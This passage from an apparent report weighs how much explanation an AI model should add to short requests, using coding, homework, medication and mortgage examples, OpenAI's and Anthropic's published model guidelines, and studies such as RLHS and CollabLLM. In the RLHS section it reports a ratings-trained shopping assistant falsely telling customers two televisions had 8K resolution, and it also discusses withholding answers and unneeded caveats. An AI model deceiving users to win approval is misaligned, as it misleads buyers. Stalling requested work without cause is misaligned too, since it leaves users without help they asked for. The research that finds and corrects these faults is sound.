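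A simpler check is whether the addition makes the user less likely to need another question. If the assistant asks "Would you like to know the mistake most people make here?", the user has to send another message to find out. Stating the mistake in ten words usually saves that message, so a company trying to maximize conversation would have less reason to do it.

The objection that additions take up users' time can't be fully answered. An extra 12 words take about three seconds to read, which is easy to justify if they prevent a mistake. An extra 200 words take nearly 50 seconds, and most readers may not need them. The argument for offering depth is therefore much stronger for a sentence than for a page. Across a whole group of users, how the time spent reading compares with the harm from missing information depends on whether the assistant gives short or long answers by default.

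### Four ways to give people more

The fourth premise is about *offering* depth, but an assistant can give people more than they asked for in at least four ways. These differ mainly in what someone who wanted only the answer has to do.

| Act | What the user sees first | What it costs someone who wanted only the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Offering depth | The answer and a line saying what else is available | Reading one more line |
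| Adding depth | The answer with an explanation | Reading or skipping the explanation |
| Asking first | A question about what they need | Replying and waiting |
| Withholding the answer | A hint or an exercise | Doing the work or looking elsewhere |

Offering to explain more after answering, or including the explanation with the answer, is not normally paternalistic, because the user still gets the answer immediately. Including the explanation is harder to justify if it makes the answer hard to find. Asking the user a question first delays the answer, which is reasonable if the assistant can't answer well without knowing more, but harder to justify if the question is meant to interest the user in a lesson.

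Withholding the answer for the user's own good comes much closer to paternalism. Whether it is paternalism depends partly on whether the user has a right to the answer, which is more plausible for a paying customer than for someone using a free tutoring site. It also depends on consent. Someone who turns on ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, has asked to be guided through problems step by step and can turn the mode off. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them.

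*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that the value of deliberate delays and obstacles, which designers call *friction*, depended on what people were trying to do. An interruption that helps someone develop ideas may get in the way when they need a fact. The study's prototypes applied the same friction regardless of the user's aims, so interruptions that could have been useful sometimes frustrated people instead.

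*Who Thinks First?* (2026) studies a design that gives people AI help after they have engaged with a task themselves. It compares this design with one that makes people wait a similar time whatever they do, to separate the effect of engagement from that of delay. The comparison is sensible because someone who waits five minutes for an answer hasn't necessarily spent that time thinking.

### A code fix

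Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to fix a Python function, `def add(item, items=[])`, that keeps items from earlier calls. Python creates the empty list once, when it defines the function, so every call that doesn't supply a list shares the same one. The assistant can fix the problem by making the default `None` and creating a new list inside the function.

The assistant should also explain in one sentence that the calls shared a list. The programmer can read this in a few seconds, and it may help them recognize the same mistake elsewhere. It would be better to offer a full lesson on how Python handles default values than to include one. Withholding the fix until the programmer finds the mistake would be unreasonable, because people who ask for a fix at work usually need the program to run.

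Asking first would make sense if other code might rely on the shared list, since the fix could then break something. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, found that productive friction was concentrated in high-stakes, non-routine tasks. It also traced 18.8% of the conversations with friction to requests that lacked necessary details. Asking about the rest of the program can bring out such a detail, whereas asking "Would you like to understand this bug?" only delays a routine repair.

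### Homework

Suppose someone types "Solve 3(x − 2) = 12" and nothing else. The shortest answer is "x = 6". Adding the steps takes only a few more words: "Divide both sides by 3 to get x − 2 = 4, so x = 6." This serves a parent checking a child's work and gives a student a method to use on the next problem, though the student can still copy just the answer.

Withholding the answer might make the student think more, and it is easier to defend for a child than for an adult. Mill objected to paternalism toward adults, but he thought that for children the burden of proof fell on those who opposed it. But an assistant can't tell from an equation whether a child sent it. It may have come from a parent who has 20 problems to check before dinner and doesn't want to solve them again.

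The case for withholding answers is stronger when a school provides the assistant as a tutor, or a student has chosen a study mode. In a general-purpose assistant, it would be less intrusive to give a short worked solution and then offer a similar problem to try. This won't teach a student who ignores both, but in the Turkish experiment, students whose tutor withheld solutions scored no higher on the exam than students who had only their notes. So there is little evidence that withholding answers from everyone would help enough to justify it.

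### A medical question

If someone asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?", a plain "yes" could be dangerous, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can damage the kidneys when combined with some common blood pressure tablets. Following the "yes" with an offer of more information would not be enough, because the person might take the ibuprofen without reading further.

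The assistant should therefore include the warning and ask for the missing fact: "It's safest to check before taking it, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some tablets, harm your kidneys. Which tablets do you take?" The warning gives the person something safe to do even if they never reply. If the assistant asked only for the name of the tablets, someone in pain might close the conversation and take the ibuprofen.

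The warning is like telling the man about the damaged bridge. He can still cross, and most people would want to know. The warning can also be short. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, models failed on accuracy and harmlessness much more often when the case description was longer, but they remained unlikely to refer the patient to someone else or decline to answer. Telling the person to check with a pharmacist would be more useful than a page about how ibuprofen works.

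### "One sentence only"

Finally, suppose someone writes, "One sentence only: does my fixed-rate mortgage protect me if interest rates rise?" The assistant no longer has to guess how much they want. Sunstein says in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons and may know best how to live their own lives. The person may be using a screen reader, filling in a form or simply tired of long answers, and shouldn't have to explain why they want one sentence.

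Adding a second sentence or ending with an offer to say more would disobey the instruction, and asking why the user wants only one sentence would be worse. But the assistant can still choose a sentence with some depth, such as "Yes, but only until the fixed period ends, when your payments could rise." Those 13 words include the condition most likely to matter later.

A request for a short answer limits the answer's length, not its accuracy, and an urgent correction usually fits. Suppose a user says their father's face is drooping and his speech is slurred, and asks for one sentence on whether he should sleep it off. The assistant can write, "No, call an ambulance now, because this could be a stroke." If a question has no safe answer without more information, the assistant can use its one sentence to say what the answer depends on.

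## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing how their models should behave, including when a person's request may differ from what they would want on reflection. OpenAI released the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described.

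### Guessing what someone would decide

OpenAI organized the new Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

The Model Spec passage most relevant to length, quoted in full in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, will fail people in situations they hadn't anticipated. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs, which OpenAI considers a risk of paternalism or worse.

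OpenAI therefore wants GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, to consider how a user might respond if they had relevant information, saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think. If someone might regret sending an angry email, for example, GPT can say so and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision they have already made.

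For the student who wants "just the answer" at 11:40 pm, this leads to the same result as Feinberg's view. GPT could mention that the topic is on her syllabus, but it shouldn't send her a lesson on the grounds that she will be grateful tomorrow.

The passage is less helpful when a user gives no instruction about length. If the student only pastes in the question, she hasn't chosen a length that GPT could override, so GPT has to choose one based on a guess about what she wants.

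The value of human agency also leaves the question open. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Explaining a bug helps a programmer understand it and perhaps fix the next one alone. But if the programmer has declined an explanation, adding one supports their understanding while overriding their choice.

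### What happened to the guidance on length

The October 27, 2025 version of the Spec had a section on answer length. In it, OpenAI (2025) wanted responses to be thorough, detailed and educational, and preferred a complete email or working program to a partial one. It also wanted the model to avoid redundant text, which wastes users' time and developers' money, since developers generally pay by the token.

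The examples show how to balance brevity and depth. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model should name Paris and leave out the country's history and cuisine. For a question about how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, OpenAI marked the reply "probably about 100" as a violation because it lacked an explanation. The preferred reply gave the same number and then the assumptions behind it. The difference makes sense because a reader can't judge an estimate without knowing its assumptions.

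In another example, a user asks how to write a program that formats text, gets an explanation, and then asks for an example with one more feature. The preferred second reply is just the code, because the model has already explained the preliminaries. This fits the finding that an explanation that helps someone at first can get in the way once they know it.

A separate section, "Have conversational sense", called for longer answers on complicated topics, such as quantum mechanics or the small claims court, and shorter ones for chat and simple factual questions. Matching length to topic is reasonable, but it can't distinguish between people who ask the same question for different reasons, as the student and the two friends did about the p-value.

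OpenAI also explained why it wrote such defaults down. Its example was a request for code, where the model has to choose between a detailed explanation and runnable code. The model could in theory work out the answer from broader principles, but OpenAI thought this was impractical to do on the fly and worried that it would make the model less predictable.

A year later, OpenAI retired most of the Spec's detailed style guidance, which had included the rules on length. Style should now adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so working out a suitable length from principles may now be practical. It could still make the length of answers harder to predict,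 and users would then have to specify it more often.

"What people prefer" is also ambiguous, since it could mean what they want in the moment or what they would want on reflection. The passage about overlooked consequences suggests the second meaning, but training on ordinary ratings would teach a model to satisfy momentary preferences.

OpenAI is more careful about a model's opinions. Users can ask GPT to argue from a particular perspective, but GPT shouldn't infer that they want this just from what it thinks they would like to hear. The same caution could apply to depth when a user always seems pleased with one-line answers.

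The new Spec does have rules about how GPT uses information about a person. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists several. GPT shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. A preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. So if the student asks once for "just the answer" the night before an exam, GPT shouldn't conclude that she never wants explanations.

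### Easy examples and the loss of curiosity

Mowshowitz considers the old Spec solid and the new one similar overall. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict.

The angry email example has some of this problem, because nearly everyone can imagine regretting such an email, a warning takes one sentence, and the sender can ignore it. A better test would involve a person who has asked for brevity and has good reasons to be in a hurry, but would probably benefit from an explanation. That example would have to show how much the probable benefit counts against the request. The piano tuner example from 2025 showed more of this, because it put an acceptable answer next to a similar one that was too short.

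Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI removed "Be curious" and "Love humanity", two sections of the old Spec, although parts of them survive. OpenAI classed them as style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks they are more than that and wishes OpenAI had given them more authority instead.

The curiosity section encouraged models to offer more than people asked for. In one example, a user wonders how planets keep circling the sun. The preferred reply explains the balance of gravity and inertia, adds that the orbits are elliptical, and asks whether the user is curious about other parts of astronomy. In another, a user wants only "the gist" of encryption. The reply clearly explains how two apps agree on a secret key, then asks whether the user has ever looked at network traffic.

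The fact about elliptical orbits takes little time to read, and someone who finds orbits incredible would probably like it. The closing questions are harder to defend as depth, because they add no reasons or conditions and mainly invite another message. OpenAI did say elsewhere in the old Spec that questions should help tailor the conversation and not merely keep it going. A model has a better reason to offer an explanation when it would help users act on their own than when the subject is fascinating. Offering only the first kind of explanation may still lose something, since people often don't know a subject will interest them until somebody shows them the interesting part.

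### Anthropic's five considerations

*Claude's Constitution* distinguishes helpfulness from simply following instructions or pleasing the user, and lists five things Claude should pay attention to in a request.

| Consideration | What it means | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | What the person is asking for, taken neither too literally nor too liberally | Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several |
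| Final goals | The purpose behind the request | Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them |
| Background standards | Things the person expects without saying so | Claude should keep to the programming language they are using |
| Autonomy | Their right to decide matters within their own life | Claude can object to how they want a bug fixed, but should try to fix it that way |
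| Well-being | Their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests | Claude might notice the stress of someone who says they will lose their job if the code doesn't work |

Claude can serve a user's final goals and respect their autonomy by telling them about a second bug, which they would almost certainly want to know about, and leaving them to decide whether to fix it. Claude could similarly add a missing condition to a short answer without turning it into a lecture.

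Well-being is harder to apply, because almost any subject might benefit someone in the long run. To limit this, Askell and Carlsmith warn Claude not to assume too much about what a person "really" wants. They also list faults that would make Claude annoying, including unnecessary caveats, preachy wording and condescension about people's ability to make their own informed decisions.

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage people to depend on it when this isn't in their interest. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't good for them.

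This test does not assume that learning is always better. People rely on accountants and plumbers without wanting to learn their skills, and most would still endorse that choice on reflection. The programmer who needs a script to rename 400 photographs may feel the same way about Python.

The second exception gives Claude more discretion than the first because it relies on Claude's inference that dependence is bad for the person, not on the person's stated wish to learn. That inference could rest on Claude's own idea of a good life. Anthropic's example is someone who relies on Claude for emotional support. Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it. The inference is weaker in programming, where someone who asks for 50 bug fixes in a month may want to learn, want to finish a project, or be paid to fix bugs.

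### The same bug fix under both documents

Suppose a user pastes in the Python function whose calls all share one list and writes, "Fix this. No explanation." Claude and GPT have no other information about the user.

Under both documents, the model should return the corrected function without explaining the bug. The user clearly chose this, the choice mainly affects their own time, and nothing suggests they would regret it. If they had also pasted in code that depends on the shared list, a warning might still be appropriate, such as "The fix will break `load_cart`, which relies on the old behaviour." They may have overlooked that consequence, and someone who declined an explanation probably still wants the program to run.

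Suppose the same user writes, "I'm learning to program and want to be able to do this myself." Twenty minutes later, they send the same request, including "No explanation."

Anthropic's test for reliance now counts against simply handing over fixes, because the user has said they want to improve. But their autonomy still matters, and they have declined an explanation of this bug. Askell and Carlsmith call the situation "different" without specifying what Claude should do. The most plausible reading is that Claude should provide the fix and could add one line offering to help the user find the next bug themselves. Withholding the fix, or explaining it anyway, would give too much weight to the user's earlier statement about wanting to improve.

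OpenAI's rules more directly support giving only the fix. The user said they were learning, but GPT would only be inferring that they want this bug explained, and an inferred preference can't override an explicit instruction. GPT could still mention that the mistake is common and ask whether they want to know how to spot it, but it should accept their answer or their silence. Under the same rules, GPT shouldn't treat tonight's "No explanation" as permanent. If the user pastes in another bug tomorrow and writes only "Fix this", their earlier wish to learn is a good reason to add a sentence about the cause.

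The two documents would often lead to the same reply. Both companies say a model should not maximize immediate approval, and both warn against deciding what a person "really" wants (both use the quotation marks). Both also let the model raise a concern and then do as the user asks.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in how they use reflection. Anthropic has Claude judge whether a person would endorse relying on it, without requiring the person to reflect. OpenAI emphasizes helping the user reflect and restricts what GPT may do with its own prediction of what they would want. OpenAI's approach better protects users from a model that confidently misjudges them, but helping someone reflect takes their time, which may not be worthwhile when the answer is two sentences about a Python list.

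Anthropic also tells Claude to weigh long-term flourishing, while the closest values OpenAI names are agency and care. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. Rules make it easier to say which instruction takes priority when a learner declines an explanation. An emphasis on judgment may work better when the user has given no instruction, but only if the model's judgment is good.

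### Whether the models follow the documents

Two groups of researchers tested models against standards like these in 2025, before OpenAI's latest revision. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) generated prompts to test 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from developers' published guidelines. They had models judge whether the replies complied, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

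The test was deliberately limited to whether a developer's model follows the developer's own rules, as judged by that developer's models. A model could pass and still be wrong about what people need, because the judging model might have the same blind spots. But a failure is informative, because it means the developer's own systems are inconsistent about whether the model did what it should.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured six ways an assistant can support human agency, including encouraging learning, asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. Language models simulated the users and graded the replies. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models were not consistently more supportive.

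That mixed result is a reason to look at the separate measures as well as the average, since a model could correct false beliefs well and still give every learner a finished answer. The measure of learning also has to be interpreted carefully, because the same lesson that supports a student's agency would go against the wishes of someone who wanted only working code.

Both companies have since replaced the models available then, so the scores are out of date. More recently, when OpenAI published the new Spec in October 2026, it said that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as Constantin reports, and that it was testing new training methods to teach the values.

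Researchers could use the bug fix as a simple test of current models by sending the same function many times, with and without the earlier message about learning, and with and without "No explanation." If the message about learning makes a model explain more often when the user hasn't declined an explanation, the model is using what the user said about their goals. If the message also has this effect when the user has declined one, the model is treating a guess about what the user would want as the user's own decision.

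## Ways to serve both the hurried user and the reflective one

Most requests include no instruction about length, so an assistant's default determines how much most people read. A rough calculation can show how much worse off each default leaves the people it doesn't suit.

### What each default costs

Suppose one in five people who ask a certain question want a deeper answer, which adds 200 words, or 50 seconds of reading. Anyone who gets the short answer can ask for the rest in 20 seconds. Time people spend reading an explanation they wanted doesn't count as wasted.

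If everyone who wants depth asks for it, a fifth of users lose 20 seconds each when the first answer is short, or 4 seconds per user on average. When it is long, the other four-fifths lose 50 seconds each, or 40 seconds per user on average. On these figures, the short answer is the better default.

But some people won't know there is more to ask. If that is true of half the people who want depth, and each later loses the equivalent of 600 seconds, perhaps by redoing work based on a misunderstanding, the short answer takes up 62 seconds of a user's time on average.

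The assistant could add a pointer to what it left out. After the short p-value answer, this might be "The chance that the finding is false is a different number, and often much larger. I can explain why." Everyone spends five seconds reading it. If it cuts the share of users who don't know to ask from a half to a tenth, the average time lost falls to about 21 seconds.

| Default | Unwanted reading | Asking for more | Missing something | Average cost per user (seconds) |
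|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, everyone who wants more asks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Long | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Short, half don't know to ask | 0 | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Short with a pointer, a tenth don't know to ask | 5 | 3.6 | 12 | 20.6 |

In general, if a fraction w of users want depth, a fraction u of those don't know to ask, each of them loses L seconds, and the pointer takes p seconds to read, then

cost of a short answer = p + w × [20(1 − u) + Lu]

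cost of a long answer = 50(1 − w)

All the numbers are assumptions, and the ranking depends on them. The pointer is worth its five seconds only if a person who misses the explanation loses more than about 80 seconds. If the share who don't know to ask falls only to a quarter, the total is 38 seconds, barely better than the long answer.

Users may also lose less time to the long answer than the table suggests. If it opens with the short answer, and people who wanted only that spend ten seconds glancing at the rest, the average time lost drops from 40 seconds to 8. That is less than with the short answer and a pointer, so the order of an answer can matter as much as its length.

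The calculation also treats ten minutes lost by one person as equal to one second lost by each of 600 people. That is reasonable for a question about p-values, but not for one about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, where leaving out the caveat could injure someone.

### Answer first, with detail on request

A layered answer begins with the conclusion and the condition most likely to change it, then lists what else is available. The user can open the rest or ask for it. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a university tutor built this way. Students can ask for a shorter answer, more detail or a different explanation, and can adjust the level. The developers haven't yet measured whether these controls help students learn.

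Such controls work only if the model follows them. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tested this in 2024 by adding a word limit to about 800 requests. Each limit was the length of the shortest of three leading models' answers to the same request, so it was tight but achievable. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit almost half the time and Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time.

Both models are long out of date, but the remedy is still useful. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and added a length limit that fell between the two. The longer answer exceeded the limit, so it was ranked lower even if people had originally preferred it. The researchers also kept the original pairs, without limits, in the training data. The model could therefore learn to obey a limit when given one, whereas a length penalty shortens answers for everybody.

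### Asking and remembering

An assistant could instead ask each user, "Short answer or full explanation?" If replying takes 20 seconds, this takes about as much time per user, on average, as the pointer. But someone who doesn't know what the full explanation contains has little reason to choose it. A question about the person's situation, such as which tablets they take, is more useful because they can answer it without knowing why it matters.

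Models have trouble telling when a clarifying question is necessary. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Llama model to work with users over several turns, then tested it on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. The model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and about 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. If 200 of 1,000 questions were ambiguous, the model would ask for clarification on about 106 of those and 221 of the clear ones, so about two-thirds of its requests would be unnecessary.

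Simply instructing a model to ask questions seems to work worse. In the same research, people who wrote documents with a model prompted this way took about 6% longer than people who used the unmodified model. One user of the prompted model complained that it asked the same questions "over and over".

An assistant that remembers preferences doesn't have to ask each time. But it is hard to know how widely a preference applies, since someone may want explanations in statistics and just the answer in cooking. The business school's tutor handles this by keeping a separate history for each course. OpenAI's rule against turning a one-off request into a lasting preference addresses the same problem. Users also need a way to see and correct what the assistant has remembered, because a wrong guess would otherwise affect every later answer.

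### Modes for learning

People who want to learn can also choose a learning mode. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes instructions, written with teachers and other specialists, that make ChatGPT ask guiding questions, give hints and set quizzes. ChatGPT estimates the right level from the user's replies and earlier chats. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports that when a student asks outright for the answer, ChatGPT reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn.

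Claude's learning mode also guides students towards an answer without doing the work for them, as BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* explains. Gemini's equivalent, Guided Learning, explains a concept gradually and checks understanding with short questions, according to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025).

*TeachLM* (2025), which proposes a different way of building AI tutors, reports informal tests of all three modes on subjects from quadratic equations to black holes. The models spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew or wanted to achieve. When they did ask, the student's answers seemed to make little difference to what followed. When OpenAI launched study mode, it warned that relying on instructions would make the mode's behaviour somewhat inconsistent, and it planned to train the behaviour into its main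 models later. The tests are more than a year old, so the current modes may be better.

Researchers have begun to test these modes in classrooms. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that assigned 48 mathematics classes either to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. The final analysis included 1,423 students.

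The trial compared the mode with ordinary lessons, not with ordinary Gemini, so it can't separate the effect of the mode's hints and questions from the effect of having an AI assistant at all. The students also used the mode in scheduled lessons, so the trial provides little evidence about a student who has to choose it alone at home.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) left the design to teachers. Some set up a tutor that withheld final answers to practice problems, or a programming assistant that explained errors without writing graded code. One assistant released the answers to a practice exam one at a time and explained each. Others explained concepts or answered questions about deadlines. Because the designs varied so much, the overall benefit doesn't show whether withholding answers helped. But it suggests that a teacher who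 knows the course can make some of the choices that a general assistant has to guess at.

### Designs that make people think

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether small changes to an interface could stop people from accepting an AI's advice without checking it. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the pictures.

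Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, sometimes with a note of how confident the AI was. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds.

| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
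| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The three designs reduced over-reliance but barely changed overall accuracy, and people with no AI still did much better on the pictures the AI got wrong. The table implies that when the AI was right, people using the designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. So people using the designs probably rejected some good advice as well as some bad advice. Rejecting good advice matters more with today's assistants, which are right about many everyday questions far more often than three times in four.

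Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence is mainly a correlation, in which people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. The difference between ratings of 3.78 and 3.62 was too small to be statistically reliable, though people did find the three designs more complex. A developer who chose a design by its ratings might still pick the wrong one, because the ratings would not show the difference between 8% and 27%.

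On average, the designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than they helped others. The gap was clearest when people had to choose both ingredients correctly. On the simpler task of finding the main source of carbohydrates, both groups improved by a similar amount when the AI was wrong. This is some reason to give users a small task, such as predicting the answer before seeing it, rather than a long series of questions.

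Clicking to see a suggestion worked about as well as waiting 30 seconds for it, and a person in a hurry can click at once. For people who have said they want to practise, a layered answer could similarly show a hint and a button that reveals the answer. For everyone else, even one extra click delays the answer for no clear reason.

### Rating answers after the consequences

An interface can make better use of a model's answers, but the model's training still affects what those answers contain. *RLHS* changes the training by delaying the rating. Its main experiment used a shopping assistant. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, for example, and can learn about the three available models only by asking the assistant. Training then works as follows:

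1. The assistant talks to a simulated customer.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A second model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
5. A learning algorithm makes the assistant's behaviour in the preferred experience more likely.

Ordinary RLHF skips the third step, so the customer has to predict whether the purchase will work out. The assistant can influence that prediction by making a product sound better than it is. In one example, an assistant trained this way said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A rating given after the purchase removes the benefit of such a claim.

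The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 real people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

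The value was −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers would return what they bought. The two assistants were almost equally good if judged only by the first row.

The participants made imaginary purchases with a simple requirement, and the experiment didn't vary the length or depth of the advice. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so the simulation can show the outcome with little information about the customer. To apply the method to the p-value question, a developer would have to simulate what a student understood from each answer and how they did on the next problem. A language model that can already answer statistics questions may be a poor substitute for a student still learning the subject.

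The method can also miss harm when people never find out what information they lacked. In the experiment with real people, those who bought nothing received no new information before giving their second rating, so they had no way to know if a false statement had put them off a suitable television. A reader whose short answer leaves out a condition may be in the same position, unless the simulation or a later test reveals the condition.

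### Looking ahead over a conversation

Wu and colleagues judge each reply by the conversation it leads to. Their method starts with a simulated user who has a hidden goal, such as a particular document to write. For each possible reply, a model plays out the next few turns of the conversation. The training process then scores the whole conversation:

score = success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interaction

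The penalty grows with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another model rates interaction from 0 to 1. The reply's reward is the average score over its simulated continuations, and replies with higher rewards become more likely.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply gives a full program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asks a few questions first. A model judging the replies on immediate helpfulness preferred the full program because it looked more complete. The questions were preferred when the replies were judged on what followed, because they led to a program that did what the user wanted.

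The trained model achieved more with less text than the Llama model it started from.

| Task | Success before | Success after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents (similarity to the target, out of 100) | 32.2 | 36.8 | 2,490 | 2,000 |
| Programming | 9.3% | 13.0% | 1,590 | 1,310 |
| Mathematics | 11.0% | 16.5% | 3,400 | 2,370 |

The success rates are very low by current standards, since the model had only 8 billion parameters and the mathematics problems were hard. Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write documents with one of the assistants. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original, and they finished 10.4% sooner. But everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show how many people would have preferred a quick draft without a conversation.

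A developer who scores replies by looking ahead with a simulated student must still choose that student's goal, and the choice can determine which reply scores higher. Suppose the assistant can give the answer "about 9%" in 5 tokens or the same answer with an explanation in 80, with a penalty of 0.001 per token. If the goal is to finish this problem, both replies succeed, and the short one scores higher because its penalty is smaller. If the goal is to solve the next problem alone, and the explanation raises the chance of that from 40% to 60%, the explanation scores 0.52 after the length penalty and the bare answer about 0.40.

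Developers also need to be careful with the rating for interaction, because giving it too much weight could teach an assistant to prolong conversations, as critics of engagement fear. The length penalty discourages this only when it is larger than the extra reward for talking.

### A reward model for one person

Developers could also try to learn the goal from each user, as Blair and colleagues did with their reflective conversations. Their system chose topics for discussion by grouping similar examples of behaviour and showing the user a typical one from each group.

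After the discussion, the system selected the example for which its prediction of the user's approval was least certain. It measured uncertainty as 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of approval and disapproval, so an 80/20 split scored 0.4 and an even split scored 1. The user judged that example, and the system added the judgment to the record. A language model given the whole record then served as that person's reward model.

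In the study about respectful behaviour, these reward models were right 68% of the time, compared with 59% without the reflective conversation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People's ideas of respect varied so much that a model trained on everyone's judgments together did no better than guessing. In the second study, about a self-driving car's decisions in an accident, the conversation raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, but conventional models trained on 30 of each person's own judgments reached 79%.

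The conversations took an average of 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. People in the second study judged 50 examples in about 12 minutes, so 30 would have taken around 7. A few minutes of rating may therefore be more useful than a longer discussion when people can easily tell which of two answers they like. Discussion seems more valuable when people haven't yet worked out what they want, as several participants said of respect.

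Neither study was about chatbot answers. If a 16-minute conversation saved someone 50 seconds of unwanted reading per answer, it would make up for the time it took after about 19 answers. At 68% accuracy, though, the reward model would be wrong in nearly a third of cases. A user could correct many of those errors by typing "shorter" or "why?", and those corrections might also be an easier way to learn the user's preference than the conversation.

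### Waiting months for the result

Anderson and colleagues want developers to train at least one optional mode on what happens to people over days, weeks or longer. They propose following up with users to ask about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. They also suggest three roles for the assistant. A concierge would give the student "about 9%", a collaborator would work through the problem with her, and a coach might ask her to try it first. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why.

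The proposal is meant for life advice, not study. It makes sense for study when the user has chosen a long-term goal, but there is less reason to send a follow-up survey to someone who asked a simple factual question, such as what the capital of France is.

The main technical difficulty is *credit assignment*, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later result. If a student asks 100 questions in a term and passes the exam, the grade doesn't reveal which answers helped. A rule of thumb for experiments shows the size of the problem:

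people needed in each group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

If exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and one explanation adds 0.1 points on average, researchers would need about 360,000 students in each group for about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 100 such explanations together add 10 points, comparing students who get them all term with students who get none would take only about 36 in each group.

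So it is much easier to test a default over a whole term than to test a single answer. But such a test wouldn't show which explanations to keep, and a model learns faster from scores for individual replies. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to get more frequent feedback. A developer could score each reply for features that psychologists associate with good outcomes, which would take the fewest resources. It could also train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Collecting long-term outcomes and comparing whole conversations directly would take the most resources.

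Signals that are easier to collect can bring back the original problem. If a developer assumes that explanations help people learn and rewards every explanation, the assistant will produce more of them whether or not anyone reads them. The developer would still need to test occasionally what people can do without the assistant, to check that the signal continues to predict learning.

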